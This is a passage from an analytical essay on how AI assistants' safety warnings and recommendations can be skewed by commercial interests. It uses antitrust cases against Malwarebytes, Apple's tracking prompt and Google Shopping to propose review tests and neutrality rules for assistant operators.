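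The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2021 the district court dismissed it again, this time on the merits, as law professor Eric Goldman (2021) reported in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help*. The Ninth Circuit revived part of the case in 2023, holding that a security company may be making a factual claim that a court can test when it calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat". None of these rulings decided whether Malwarebytes had set out to hurt a competitor.

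Someone reviewing an assistant can learn more from how Malwarebytes changed its criteria than from the argument over its motive. Malwarebytes might have found a real problem in 2016, and its competitor's programs might have been the worst offenders. A reviewer could have tested this by applying the new measure of what users disliked to Malwarebytes' own program and a sample of unrelated ones. If Malwarebytes' program had scored as badly as its competitor's without being flagged, the standard would have been applied unequally, regardless of intent.

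### Apple's privacy prompt

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) system has required apps on iPhones and iPads to ask permission before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. If the user agrees, the app gets an advertising identifier that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Apple also sells personalised advertising, for example in its App Store, and does not use the ATT prompt for it.

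France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* for the way it ran the system between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim and that the prompt benefited users, but it objected to how Apple pursued that aim. The consent collected by Apple's prompt did not satisfy data protection law, so publishers had to show a second window. As a result, users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. Apple did not ask for prior consent to its own personalised ads until September 2021, and after that it asked only once.

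Apple argued that users did not know how extensively companies tracked them, that existing rules gave them too little control, and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. It also said the prompt applied equally to all publishers in the same situation. But CNIL, the French privacy regulator, had advised that a small change to the prompt would make the consent legally valid and keep the protection. This damaged Apple's case because it meant users could be protected without the extra burden on competitors.

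The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers obtain consent in a single step. According to MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position*, the authority thought Apple gained because weaker advertising income pushed developers towards paid apps and in-app purchases, on which Apple earns commission, and because Apple's own advertising became more attractive. The shift towards paid apps may have been small. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler found that ATT raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

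Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision, and its French appeal was still awaiting a ruling on the merits in April 2026.

In the preliminary assessment of Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), the prompt for other companies' apps steered users towards refusing, while Apple's prompt for its own ads steered them towards agreeing. The prompt for Apple's ads referred to "personalised" advertising, while the one for other companies' apps used the word "tracking" next to a warning hand. The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, noticed that the option to refuse came first for other companies' apps and last for Apple's ads.

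The German case ended in August 2026 with binding commitments. Apple must remove the hand and the word "tracking", make the wording and button order of the two prompts more similar, and let publishers combine the two requests for consent. An independent trustee will monitor the changes for seven years. Apple paid no fine and maintained that its rules were lawful. ZAW, one of the industry associations that complained, says in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) that the authority found an infringement, but PPC Land reports that the case closed without such a finding.

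Apple mainly argued that its own advertising was a different activity. It defined tracking as combining data across companies, and it used only data from its own services. An operator could similarly argue that the cash-advance app pays out wages the user has already earned rather than lending money, so the warning about expensive loans does not apply. A reviewer should compare the harm to the user, whatever the products are called. With either product, the user pays a fee to get money early and has less left on payday.

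Real differences between options can justify different warnings. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* quotes the Bundeskartellamt's press release, according to which the two prompts differed by more than the differences in data processing could justify. Likewise, an assistant may warn more strongly about a loan at 391% than about one at 183%, as long as it tells the borrower the cost of both.

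The German remedy also shows a risk in relying on equal treatment alone. Reuter (2026) argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that the remedy weakens a warning that had protected users well. An operator could likewise make its assistant consistent by dropping the warning about payday loans, which would leave the borrower worse off. If the evidence supports the warning, the operator should extend it to the app instead. Apple was free to do the equivalent, because the Bundeskartellamt accepted privacy rules stricter than the law requires as long as Apple did not treat its own products better.

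### How much discretion the safety team keeps

Safety teams often have to act on incomplete evidence, and a reviewer who questions their decisions might make them too cautious to warn anyone. Goldman made this argument about security software in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, predicting that the 2019 *Enigma* decision would paralyse vendors and leave consumers less protected. Security companies and civil liberties groups, including McAfee and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had sided with Kaspersky in the *Zango* case. The worry is reasonable, because Malwarebytes was still in court in 2023 defending a classification it had made in 2016, and a smaller company might have removed the warning to avoid the expense.

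But an internal review costs far less than a lawsuit, and the reviewer can answer most of the five questions without substituting their own judgement for the safety team's.

| Question | What the safety team still decides | What an outsider can check | What requires evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does evidence support the stated severity? | How much risk justifies a warning | Published research and the loan's terms | The operator's own data on complaints or outcomes, if it relies on them |
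| Would the warning appear without a paid alternative? | The threshold for warning, on grounds other than revenue | Warnings about similar products with no paid alternative | Prompt history, experiment results and discussions of the change |
| Do own and paid products meet the same standard? | The measure of harm and the threshold | Prices, and the assistant's replies about each product | The written criteria and the dates of changes to them |
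| Does the destination reduce the named harm? | Which of several suitable alternatives to recommend | The destination's price and terms | What happened to the users it referred |
| Did the assistant offer a free option or buying nothing? | Which free option suits the user | The reply | The list of options the assistant could choose from |

The questions about equal standards, the destination and free options leave the team most of its discretion. A team can warn about every loan above 50% a year if it applies the same rule to the partner's app. The reviewer checks whether the team follows its own standard, which is easier than deciding what the standard should be.

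The severity question restricts the team most. Applied rigidly, it would stop an assistant from warning about a new loan scam until researchers had studied it. The team should be able to issue a provisional warning that claims no more than the evidence supports. User reports are enough to say "Several users have reported that this lender took money without permission", but calling the lender a scam requires much more evidence. The team can set a date to review the evidence. If the warning sends people to a paid partner in the meantime, the operator can suspend the fee or remove the partner from those replies so that it doesn't earn money from the warning.

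Only the question about a missing paid alternative depends mainly on evidence from inside the company. An outsider may see that an assistant warns about payday loans and not overdrafts, but cannot tell whether the operator chose this to benefit the partner or never thought about overdrafts. The prompt's history may show who added the warning, and the experiment records may show that the operator kept it because it raised sign-ups.

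Companies do not always hand over internal documents that support their design choices. French investigators noticed that Apple had put the setting for its own advertising at the bottom of the privacy menu and the one for other companies' tracking near the top. Apple replied that every item was equally visible and accessible. The investigators asked for internal documents supporting the placement, and Apple did not respond.

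European competition law generally expects a dominant company to show that its restrictions are necessary and proportionate. An operator of any size can apply the same burden of proof in its own reviews by treating a missing record as a failed check. This gives the safety team a reason to record why it is changing a threshold when it makes the change. If the team lowers the threshold from 400% to 200% a month after the company signs a cash-advance partner, a note written then citing new complaints about payday lenders would help its case. The reviewer should still ask why the team stopped at 200%, just above the rate the partner charges.

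## What the Google Shopping case established

The European Commission's case over Google Shopping concerned a quality rule that Google applied to its competitors but not to itself. The case ran from the first complaint in November 2009 to the final judgment in September 2024 and produced detailed public evidence of how placement changes what people choose.

The first complaint came from Foundem, a small British comparison shopping service. Such services let people compare prices across online shops but do not sell the products themselves. Foundem's founders, Shivaun and Adam Raff, said Google had pushed their site so far down its results that few people could find it.

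Other companies, trade associations and consumer groups complained too. The Commission opened proceedings in 2010 and at first tried to settle. In 2014 it told the complainants that Google's third set of proposed commitments might be enough, but it changed its mind after 19 complainants responded. On 27 June 2017 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position in general search in 13 countries and fined it €2.42 billion.

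### How Google exempted its own service

Google brought its comparison service, Froogle, to Europe in 2004, but it did badly as a separate website. According to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2017), an internal Google document from 2006 said that "Froogle simply doesn't work". From 2008 Google promoted the service through its main search page instead.

The General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, describes how Google's algorithms demoted competing comparison services in *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2021). When someone searched for a washing machine in 2012, Google's general algorithm first ranked pages from across the web, including those of comparison services. Adjustment algorithms then moved some sites down. The best known, Panda, penalised sites with little original content, which affected comparison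 services because they mostly repeat information from shops. Google had identified 361 competing services, and the Commission found that the adjustments had affected the great majority of them.

Google's own service had many of the same characteristics, but Google did not apply these algorithms to it. Google showed the service's results with pictures and prices in a box, usually above or level with the first ordinary results. Competitors could appear only as plain blue links. In an internal email, a Google employee said the placement was meant to "dramatically increase traffic".

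The box first showed unpaid product results, but in 2013 Google replaced it in Europe with the Shopping Unit, which contained only advertisements.

The Commission objected that Google did not apply its penalty for sites with little original content, or its promotion of results in a shopping box, equally between its own service and its rivals. It did not dispute that such sites might deserve a low rank or that a shopping box might help people. In the payday loan example, an assistant would be applying its standard unequally if it ranked every lender with a high annual rate lower but never checked the partner's cash-advance app.

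### What the Commission measured

The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries, along with traffic records, company documents, surveys and experiments. It found that even the highest-ranked competing service appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

Few people click past the first page of search results. On desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the top result alone received about 35%. The first result on the second page received about 1%.

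These figures do not show that position causes clicks, because a good search engine puts the most relevant pages first and people would choose many of them anyway. Separating the two explanations requires moving a result without changing it. When the first result moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks. According to the General Court, the Commission drew on studies by Microsoft for its finding that position matters regardless of a page's relevance. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome because it runs a competing search engine, Bing, but moving a result is still a much better test of cause than comparing click shares.

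The Commission then looked at what happened to traffic after Google introduced the practice in each country.

| Country | Practice began | Growth in traffic to Google's service |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2008 | 45-fold |
| Germany | January 2008 | 35-fold |
| France | October 2010 | 19-fold |
| Netherlands | May 2011 | 29-fold |
| Spain | May 2011 | 17-fold |
| Italy | May 2011 | 14-fold |

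The multiples are large partly because a service that "simply doesn't work" starts with few visitors, and they cover periods of different lengths. The losses of competing services are more informative. After Google demoted them, certain sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. These figures are for individual sites, not industry averages. But in the five largest markets, the visibility of competing services in Google's results peaked around the turn of 2011, then dropped abruptly after Panda arrived and never recovered, and a gradual change in shopping habits would not explain such a sudden drop.

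Google suggested that competitors were instead struggling because shoppers had come to prefer platforms such as Amazon. That may well account for some of the long-term decline, but it doesn't easily explain why traffic to Google's own comparison service kept growing.

### Why the courts rejected Google's defence

Google first argued that it had improved its product. It said it had added the boxes because people searching for a washing machine wanted pictures and prices. Competition law allows a dominant company to compete by making a better product, even if weaker competitors disappear.

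The General Court accepted that last principle but found that the argument covered only Google's promotion of its own service. Google had also demoted competitors under rules from which it exempted itself, and it did not claim that the exemption improved anything. The Commission also argued that even if grouped shopping results helped users, this did not explain why Google showed only its own. In the court's view, a company can cite product improvements to try to justify unequal treatment, but they do not stop the treatment from being an abuse in the first place.

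Three circumstances helped persuade the court that Google's conduct was not normal competition. Comparison services needed Google's traffic, because more visitors attracted more shops and gave the services more data to improve their results. Users tended to assume that the most visible results were the most relevant. Competing services could not effectively replace the lost visitors through apps, text ads, social networks or other search engines.

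Google's other main argument was that the law did not oblige it to help competitors. In *Bronner* (1998), a case about an Austrian newspaper publisher's delivery network, the Court of Justice had set strict conditions for making a dominant company share something it built for itself. Refusing access must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking it, the refusal must have no objective justification, and no actual or potential substitute may exist. Google said the Commission was in effect demanding access to its boxes and had not shown that these conditions were met.

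The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024). The boxes were part of the results page, which competitors could already access. The dispute was about the terms on which competitors appeared there, so the *Bronner* conditions did not apply. The Commission also had not required Google to share the boxes. Google could choose how to comply as long as it treated competing services no less favourably than its own.

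Google also objected that the Commission had never examined whether the affected services were as efficient as Google's. The Court rejected that argument and dismissed the whole appeal, as it announced in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

The General Court annulled the Commission's further finding that the practice strengthened Google's position in general search, because the evidence was too imprecise, but it left the fine unchanged.

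The judgments also leave a lot of conduct lawful. A company may be dominant, enter a neighbouring market and succeed there, even if competitors leave as a result. Google's relevance criteria were not unlawful, and neither the box nor the demotions had raised competition objections separately. The Court of Justice added that a dominant company does not, as a general rule, depart from fair competition just by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Google broke the law by combining promotion of its own service with demotion of its competitors, in a market where they had no alternative source of visitors.

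### Removing one cause at a time

Google said two of its own studies showed that traffic to competing services barely changed when the boxes were absent. One was an ablation experiment, which removes a feature to see what changes. The other was a differences-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time where a feature appeared with changes where it did not.

The studies did not convince the courts, because they removed the boxes but left the demotions in place. A competitor demoted to the fourth page stays there when the box above the first result disappears. The Commission had objected to the combination of the two practices, so a proper comparison would have to remove both.

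This part of the judgment is useful to anyone running such an experiment on an assistant. Suppose an operator adds a line favouring its partner to the system prompt and connects a catalogue that contains only the partner's products. With invented numbers, the assistant then recommends the cash-advance app in 30 of 100 conversations. Without the line, the count is still 27, because the catalogue offers little else. With the line and a full catalogue, it is 25, and with a full catalogue and no line, it is 8. Someone who removes one cause at a time finds effects of 3 and 5 percentage points and may conclude that commercial influence is small, although the two causes together account for 22 points.

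Google objected that each practice was lawful alone, so removing either one would end the abuse. It argued that the courts, by removing both, had blamed the abuse for the effects of a lawful quality filter. The Court of Justice answered that the two practices had redirected users only in combination.

The objection is stronger for an assistant, because the baseline removes only the commercial interest. If the operator limited the catalogue to licensed lenders for safety reasons, before it had any partner, the baseline should keep that limit. If the operator left out the credit union because it pays nothing, the experimenter should put it back. If a sound safety rule exempts only the partner, the experimenter should keep the rule and remove the exemption.

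The Court of Justice also held that the Commission must prove that the conduct caused the effects, but does not always have to model what would have happened without it. The Commission may rely on market data, documents and accounts from companies in the market. The accused company may offer its own model, but the model must cover all of the conduct.

### Why the US regulator closed its inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated similar complaints and reached the opposite result. On 3 January 2013 its five commissioners unanimously closed the search-bias part of the inquiry.

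In its closing statement, the FTC concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its results and that any harm to competitors was incidental. Google typically tested how its shopping and other specialised results affected users, and moved them down when a high position made the page worse. Click data suggested that users had benefited to some extent. Other search engines had adopted many of the same designs, which suggested that the designs did more than exclude Google's competitors. The FTC also thought that the changes that demoted some competing sites could plausibly be seen as improving the results overall. It did not want to second-guess a company's product design when the company had a plausible justification supported by ample evidence.

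The two authorities examined different countries, and the Commission had four more years of evidence, but they differed mainly in what they asked. The FTC asked whether Google had a good reason for its design, while the Commission first asked whether Google had applied the same rules to itself and considered reasons only after finding that it had not. Scholars who debate whether search engines can be neutral at all also divide on this point.

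The FTC's evidence supports showing the shopping box better than it supports exempting Google's comparison service from the penalty for unoriginal content that applied to similar services. If people clicked on shopping results with pictures, that is a reason to show pictures, but it doesn't justify the exemption. The FTC also included no click figures in its statement, so outsiders cannot judge how large the benefit was.

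An operator could easily pass the FTC's test and fail the Commission's. It might show that borrowers who received a warning and the name of an app were more satisfied than borrowers who received neither. That evidence would justify warning borrowers and naming some alternative, but it would not explain why the operator always named the partner's app.

### Whether the remedy worked

The Commission gave Google 90 days to start using the same processes and methods to position and display competing services as it used for its own. Google could choose how to comply, but if it failed to do so, it could face penalty payments of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover.

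Google kept the Shopping Unit and let competing comparison services bid for places in it. It ran Google Shopping as a separate business that bid in the same auctions. The arrangement was still in place in 2026, when PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* described how it worked. A shop that wants to appear in the unit must go through a comparison service, which chooses which of the shop's offers to bid on and pays Google for each click.

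This is formally equal treatment, but nearly all the ads in the unit send the user directly to the shop, and those that lead to a comparison site fill an insignificant fraction of the places. A competing service can therefore win many auctions and still receive few visitors, even though the Commission had said these services needed visitors to improve. The auction also costs the bidders different amounts, because a competitor's payment leaves the company while a payment from Google Shopping to Google stays within the same group.

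Competitors soon complained that the remedy had failed. *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (2020), a study by the law firm Hausfeld, makes the same accusation using data from 25 comparison services. Hausfeld represents claimants against Google, so the study is best read as one side's case.

Courts have since begun awarding damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million, including interest, to Idealo, a German comparison service, and about €107 million to Producto, the company behind another. Google said it would appeal. Idealo had asked for at least €3.3 billion and was awarded about a seventh of that. Claimants can rely on the Commission's decision to establish the abuse, but they still have to show what they would have earned without it.

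A court in Stockholm has also ruled for Klarna, which owns the comparison service PriceRunner. PPC Land reports that Google lost £950 million in the case and that the court found the abuse had never stopped. That finding carries more weight than Hausfeld's accusation because the court heard both sides. In the United Kingdom, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) dealt with an early question in several claims based on the 2017 decision.

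### A ban that does not require proof of harm

A case that takes 15 years comes too late for many of the businesses it is meant to protect. The EU's Digital Markets Act therefore sets rules in advance for gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission designates as important gateways between businesses and users. Article 6(5) bars gatekeepers from favouring their own products and services over similar ones from other companies in ranking and in the related crawling and indexing. It also requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

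These obligations have applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google's parent, Alphabet, had not complied. *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games among the services that Google Search favours.

According to PPC Land, the Commission asks whether the company offers a distinct service within or beside its search results, whether others offer similar services that also appear there, and whether the company treats its own more favourably. This test is much easier to apply than the one in the Shopping case, because the Commission need not define a market or show that anyone lost traffic. Alphabet objected that there was no evidence of harm to competitors, suppliers or users, and the Commission replied that the law did not require such evidence.

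Alphabet also argued that two services are similar only if users treat them as alternatives. The Commission looked instead at what each service does. By that standard, a cash-advance app and a credit union's small loan would probably be similar, since both provide money before payday, even if few borrowers compare them.

The Commission's view of ranking covers a service's position, how often it appears, how much information accompanies it, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it on the page. The Commission does not regard treatment as equal if other companies must become Alphabet's business partners to get equal prominence and Alphabet cannot justify this. In its view, the requirement turns them into suppliers to Alphabet's own service. An operator makes a similar offer when it says any lender may appear in its assistant if the lender signs a referral agreement.

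The fine for Google Search was €460 million, about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover. Euronews reported a total of €890 million in *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026), and the rest related to Google's app store. Alphabet had 60 days from notification to comply, or until 21 September 2026 if counted from the date of the decision. It can either give similar services the same prominence as its own or stop giving its own services prominence. If Alphabet misses the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt another decision before imposing daily penalties.

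Whether Google's changes will be enough is disputed, as it was after 2017. Google had begun testing new displays for shopping, hotels and flights, and the Commission spoke of substantial progress on the day it imposed the fine. But in their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published the same day, the European railway association CER and other industry groups said that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved.

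The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. PPC Land reports that the Commission was still discussing how the decision's principles apply to them and had given no timetable. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine came under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and does not make OpenAI subject to Article 6(5).

### What carries over to assistants

The Commission's method applies to AI assistants better than its legal conclusion does. Its investigators checked Google's own service against the rule that demoted competitors, and a reviewer can do the same with an assistant's safety criteria. The Commission also examined promotion and demotion together, so a reviewer following its method would check how the assistant's response affects both the payday lender it warns about and the app it recommends.

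These rules apply to few assistants. Article 102 of the EU treaty, the basis for the Shopping case, covers only dominant companies, and Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act covers only designated gatekeepers. A budgeting service with a few thousand customers is neither, so it could send every customer to its partner without breaking either rule, though consumer protection or financial law might still apply.

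Both rules also deal mainly with companies that favour their own services. In the loan example, someone else owns the app and pays for the referral. Article 6(5)'s requirement of fair ranking conditions might cover such a deal if a gatekeeper made it, but the ban on favouring one's own products would not obviously cover it.

The harm from an assistant's steering also differs from the harm in Google Shopping. Competition law protects consumers largely by protecting the businesses that compete for them, so the Commission could prove its case by showing that comparison services had lost traffic and might close. It did not have to show that any shopper had overpaid. With an assistant, the first concern is the borrower who pays $15 for an advance when the credit union would have charged $4. That can happen without any lender going out of business, and an assistant too small to affect any competitor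 can still do it thousands of times.

The Commission could report that competitors appeared on page four because Google's search results are a visible list. When an assistant names only one lender, a reviewer has to ask the same question many times and count how often each lender appears. The Commission's click figures do not apply to such an answer either, because moving a link from first to third place is a much smaller change than leaving it out.

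Equal treatment is also harder to define when there is only one answer. Google could add competing services to its box or remove the box. An assistant that names one lender cannot give ten lenders the same prominence, and if it lists all ten, the borrower still has to compare them. It could alternate, recommending the app to one borrower and the credit union to the next. That would be fair to the lenders, but if the credit union is cheaper, half the borrowers would get the worse loan.

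## Writing a neutrality rule for recommended alternatives

A neutrality rule sets out which interests and criteria may determine what an assistant recommends. An operator could write one to be fair to lenders, by giving each a share of the mentions, or to protect borrowers, by not letting fees determine which lenders they hear about. These aims conflict when one lender is cheaper than another. Scholars argued over much the same choice for search engines, and their dispute helps show which kind of rule is easier to defend.

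### The search neutrality dispute

In December 2009 Adam Raff, the Foundem co-founder whose complaint began the Google Shopping case, called in the *New York Times* for regulators to require "search neutrality", meaning that search engines would have to rank results without regard to whose business they helped. Raff compared this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Freedom to Tinker's *Search Neutrality ≠ Net Neutrality* (2009) rejected the comparison within days, on the grounds that a search engine is only useful because it puts some pages above others, while an internet provider can carry every page on equal terms.

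The law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale had already made a more careful case for oversight in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008). They argued that neither competition nor better technology was likely to stop search engines from manipulating results, and that a regulator could supervise them without making them reveal important trade secrets.

Manne and Wright, also legal scholars, thought this debate had turned to remedies before establishing whether search bias came from a market failure or did enough harm to justify regulation.

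*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) includes a small model of when the market would be enough. A shop earns a commission if it ranks an expensive product first, and suffers a loss if this disappoints a customer who wanted the cheap one. The shop follows the customer's wishes if the loss would be greater than the commission, and otherwise has no reason to. An operator offered a $40 referral fee would therefore have a reason to follow a borrower's wishes only if it expected a disappointed borrower to cost it more than $40. But a borrower who never learns about the credit union will not be disappointed, so the expected loss may be close to zero. Bracha and Pasquale's doubts about competition therefore seem well founded for assistants.

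Another law professor, James Grimmelmann, made the best-known case against neutrality in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, published in January 2011. Ranking is subjective because a search engine has to guess what different users want, but a regulator needs an objective standard. Grimmelmann argued that most neutrality proposals either avoid this problem or impose a standard that users would not have chosen. He thought the proposals would probably make results "spammier, more confusing, and less diverse". Websites compete for attention, sometimes by abusive means, and users rely on search engines to protect them. Matt Cutts quoted this conclusion in *An interesting essay on search neutrality* and urged people to read the whole essay. Cutts was not a disinterested reader, since he led Google's work against web spam.

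The objection applies to the borrower too. A ranking by cost might put the credit union first. A ranking by speed would put the cash-advance app first, and a ranking by help with the debts behind the shortfall would favour the counsellor. No order is neutral among these aims, and if the assistant doesn't choose between them, it leaves the order to chance.

A rule giving comparable lenders equal exposure would not work, because someone has to decide which lenders are comparable, and every lender left out can complain. A legal lender charging 900% a year could demand as many mentions as a credit union, and the assistant would have to give up some of the judgement that makes it useful.

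A rule against paid influence doesn't require a correct ranking, only that the assistant list the options in the same order as it would if nobody paid. An operator that values speed may put the app first, as long as it would do so without being paid. People who accept Grimmelmann's argument can still want such a rule. In *Grimmelman non search neutrality*, the writer David Weinberger agreed that relevance is not objective, but still wanted assurance that companies were not paying for higher positions without a clear label.

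Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* later took a similar position, describing search engines as advisers to their users rather than neutral conduits or editors with opinions. On this theory, users cannot demand a single correct ranking, but they can expect loyalty, and they have a legitimate complaint when a search engine deliberately misleads them about which results it considers relevant.

The rule against paid influence allows a careless ranking if nobody paid for it. It is also hard to apply when a commercial deal changes the information available. Suppose the partner gives the operator live data on fees and approval times, and the assistant then recommends the partner's app more often because it can describe it precisely. The operator might have wanted such data anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to the deal. A practical answer is for the operator to accept the same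 data from any lender, and to leave it out of the ranking until lenders without a deal have had a fair chance to supply it.

### Six rules an operator could adopt

The simplest rule separates ads from answers, as OpenAI promises to do in ChatGPT. It stops a sponsor from buying a mention in the reply and lets users see which part is the ad. It does not cover a warning that makes the ad below it more valuable, the operator's own products, or a referral deal the operator doesn't call advertising. The operator bears most of the cost because it gives up the placement sponsors would probably value most.

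An operator can instead apply the same criteria to every option, whether it is the operator's own, paid or unpaid. This is close to the principle of equal treatment in the Google Shopping decision, and it would stop an operator from exempting a partner's app from a limit on annual rates. But the operator can still choose criteria that suit the partner, or leave the credit union out of the catalogue so that nobody scores it. The rule also takes work to apply, because a counsellor and a loan do different things and small nonprofits rarely publish data in a form a ranking system can use.

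A ban on paid destinations in safety redirections addresses the trigger effect as well as the destination effect, because an operator that earns nothing from a redirection has no fee to gain by warning more people. The ban doesn't cover payments from the businesses that users should be warned about, so an operator paid by payday lenders still gains by warning too rarely. An operator might also avoid the ban by relabeling its redirections as ordinary recommendations. And a borrower who needs cash tonight may never hear about the app that would suit them best if that app pays the operator.

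Banning the payment instead of the product avoids most of that last drawback. The assistant may name the app, but the app's company pays nothing for a sign-up that follows a warning. The contract has to say how long the ban lasts, or the operator could collect its fee when the borrower returns the next morning. This version does not work for the operator's own products, because the operator cannot waive its profit on them so easily. An operator could exclude those products from redirections or require a second person to approve their use.

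One option is to have the assistant recommend alternatives from a fixed public list, as it can with crisis lines. When someone in the United States may be suicidal, an assistant can give the number 988 without ranking anything. With a fixed list, nobody can buy a place in an individual reply, and outsiders can read the list and object to it. Money can still influence who gets onto the list, and the list doesn't control how often the assistant gives warnings. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, and the recommendations can't be adapted much to the person.

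Debt is a harder case than suicide because no single phone number suits nearly everyone, but an assistant could draw on public lists. In the United States, the regulator of federal credit unions offers a credit union locator, and the Justice Department publishes a list of approved credit counselling agencies for people considering bankruptcy. Even with both, the borrower still wouldn't know who can lend $300 by Friday.

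Another approach is to give several options and state the criterion for each. The assistant might say that the credit union is cheapest, the app is fastest and the counsellor can help with existing debts. This responds well to Grimmelmann's objection, since the borrower decides what matters. But the borrower won't see any option that the operator left out, and the first one listed may still get the most attention. A worried person also has more to read, and in an emergency the extra choice isn't worth that.

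The broadest rule is a duty of loyalty, which requires the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own when they conflict. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with obligations modelled on those of doctors and lawyers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* applies similar reasoning to AI developers. Such a duty can cover schemes that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

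A duty of loyalty is also the vaguest of the six. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that loyalty to users would forbid. The duty is also hard for a reviewer to apply in practice, because a breach may depend on why someone changed a ranking. An operator that cannot tell in advance what the duty allows may stop recommending anything useful. Loyalty therefore works better as a rule's stated purpose, used to settle unclear cases, than as the whole rule.

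### A $40 fee in the ranking

Suppose the operator scores three options out of 100 for how well they meet the borrower's need. The counsellor gets 82, the credit union 79 and the partner's app 70. Only the app pays a fee, $40 per sign-up. The ranking system then adds λ points for every dollar of fee:

ranking score = need score + λ × fee

The app comes first when 70 + 40λ is greater than 82, so λ must be above 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30. It overtakes the credit union once λ is above 9 ÷ 40 = 0.225. With λ at 0.25, the app scores 80 and ranks second. A reviewer who looks only at the top recommendation would find nothing wrong, although the fee has already moved the credit union down to third.

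This arrangement is easy to recognise once a reviewer can see the formula. The operator's own records rank the counsellor first while the assistant tells the borrower something else, which Grimmelmann's version of loyalty forbids. The rule about equal criteria works only if it also excludes fees from the criteria. Otherwise, the operator could say that it applies one formula to everybody and that the counsellor scores zero on fees.

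The operator could get the same result with λ set to zero. Suppose the need score combines three ratings, with 40% of the weight on cost, 20% on speed and 40% on help with the underlying shortage of money:

| Option | Cost | Speed | Underlying help | Score at 40/20/40 | Score at 30/40/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 100 | 30 | 90 | 82 | 69 |
| Credit union | 85 | 55 | 85 | 79 | 73 |
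| Partner's app | 65 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 77.5 |

Doubling the weight on speed puts the app first. The formula doesn't include fees, it applies the same weights to every option, and the operator can truthfully say that borrowers care about speed. But if the operator changed the weights to earn more fees, fees still determined the ranking.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An operator might train its scoring model on completed sign-ups, which only the paying partner reports. The model would then score the app as successful with borrowers and the credit union as never successful. Aryal and colleagues imagine a blunter version, in which a customer asks for products sorted by rating and the shop secretly subtracts 0.2 from one brand's rating before sorting them.

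The six rules handle these two methods differently:

| Rule | Ranking adds 0.31 points per dollar | Fee shapes the scores, and λ is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ads from answers | Forbids it if paid ranking counts as advertising | Likely to miss it |
| Same criteria for all | Forbids it only if fees are not an allowed criterion | Misses it if all options get the same weights |
| No paid destinations in redirections | Keeps the app out while it pays | Keeps the app out while it pays |
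| Fixed public list | Forbids it, unless the fee bought a place on the list | Forbids it, with the same exception |
| Several options with stated criteria | Forbids it only if the operator must state the fee | Misses it, though the borrower can see that speed counted |
| Duty of loyalty | Forbids it | Forbids it, if a reviewer can show why the scores changed |

Only the ban, the list and the duty of loyalty reach the hidden method, and each has a cost that would be hard to accept everywhere. An operator can combine parts of several rules instead. For the budgeting service in the example, the rule might read:

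1. No fee, profit margin or other commercial benefit may affect when the assistant warns, which options it considers, or how it scores and orders them.
2. People who do not know the fees set the criteria and weights. They record the reason for each change and the data behind it.
3. The operator accepts no payment for a sign-up within 30 days of a safety redirection.
4. A redirection includes a suitable free option if there is one, and gives the reason for each recommendation.
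5. In an emergency, the assistant uses a fixed public list and recommends no products.

The first clause states the aim, but reviewers will rely mostly on the second and third, which they can check without guessing at motives. The 30-day period is arbitrary, and an operator should pick one that covers most of its delayed sign-ups. The second clause is also imperfect, since a scoring team may guess which company is the partner.

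### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI (2025) barred models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of large language models. The rule had the highest level of authority, so neither operators nor users could override it.

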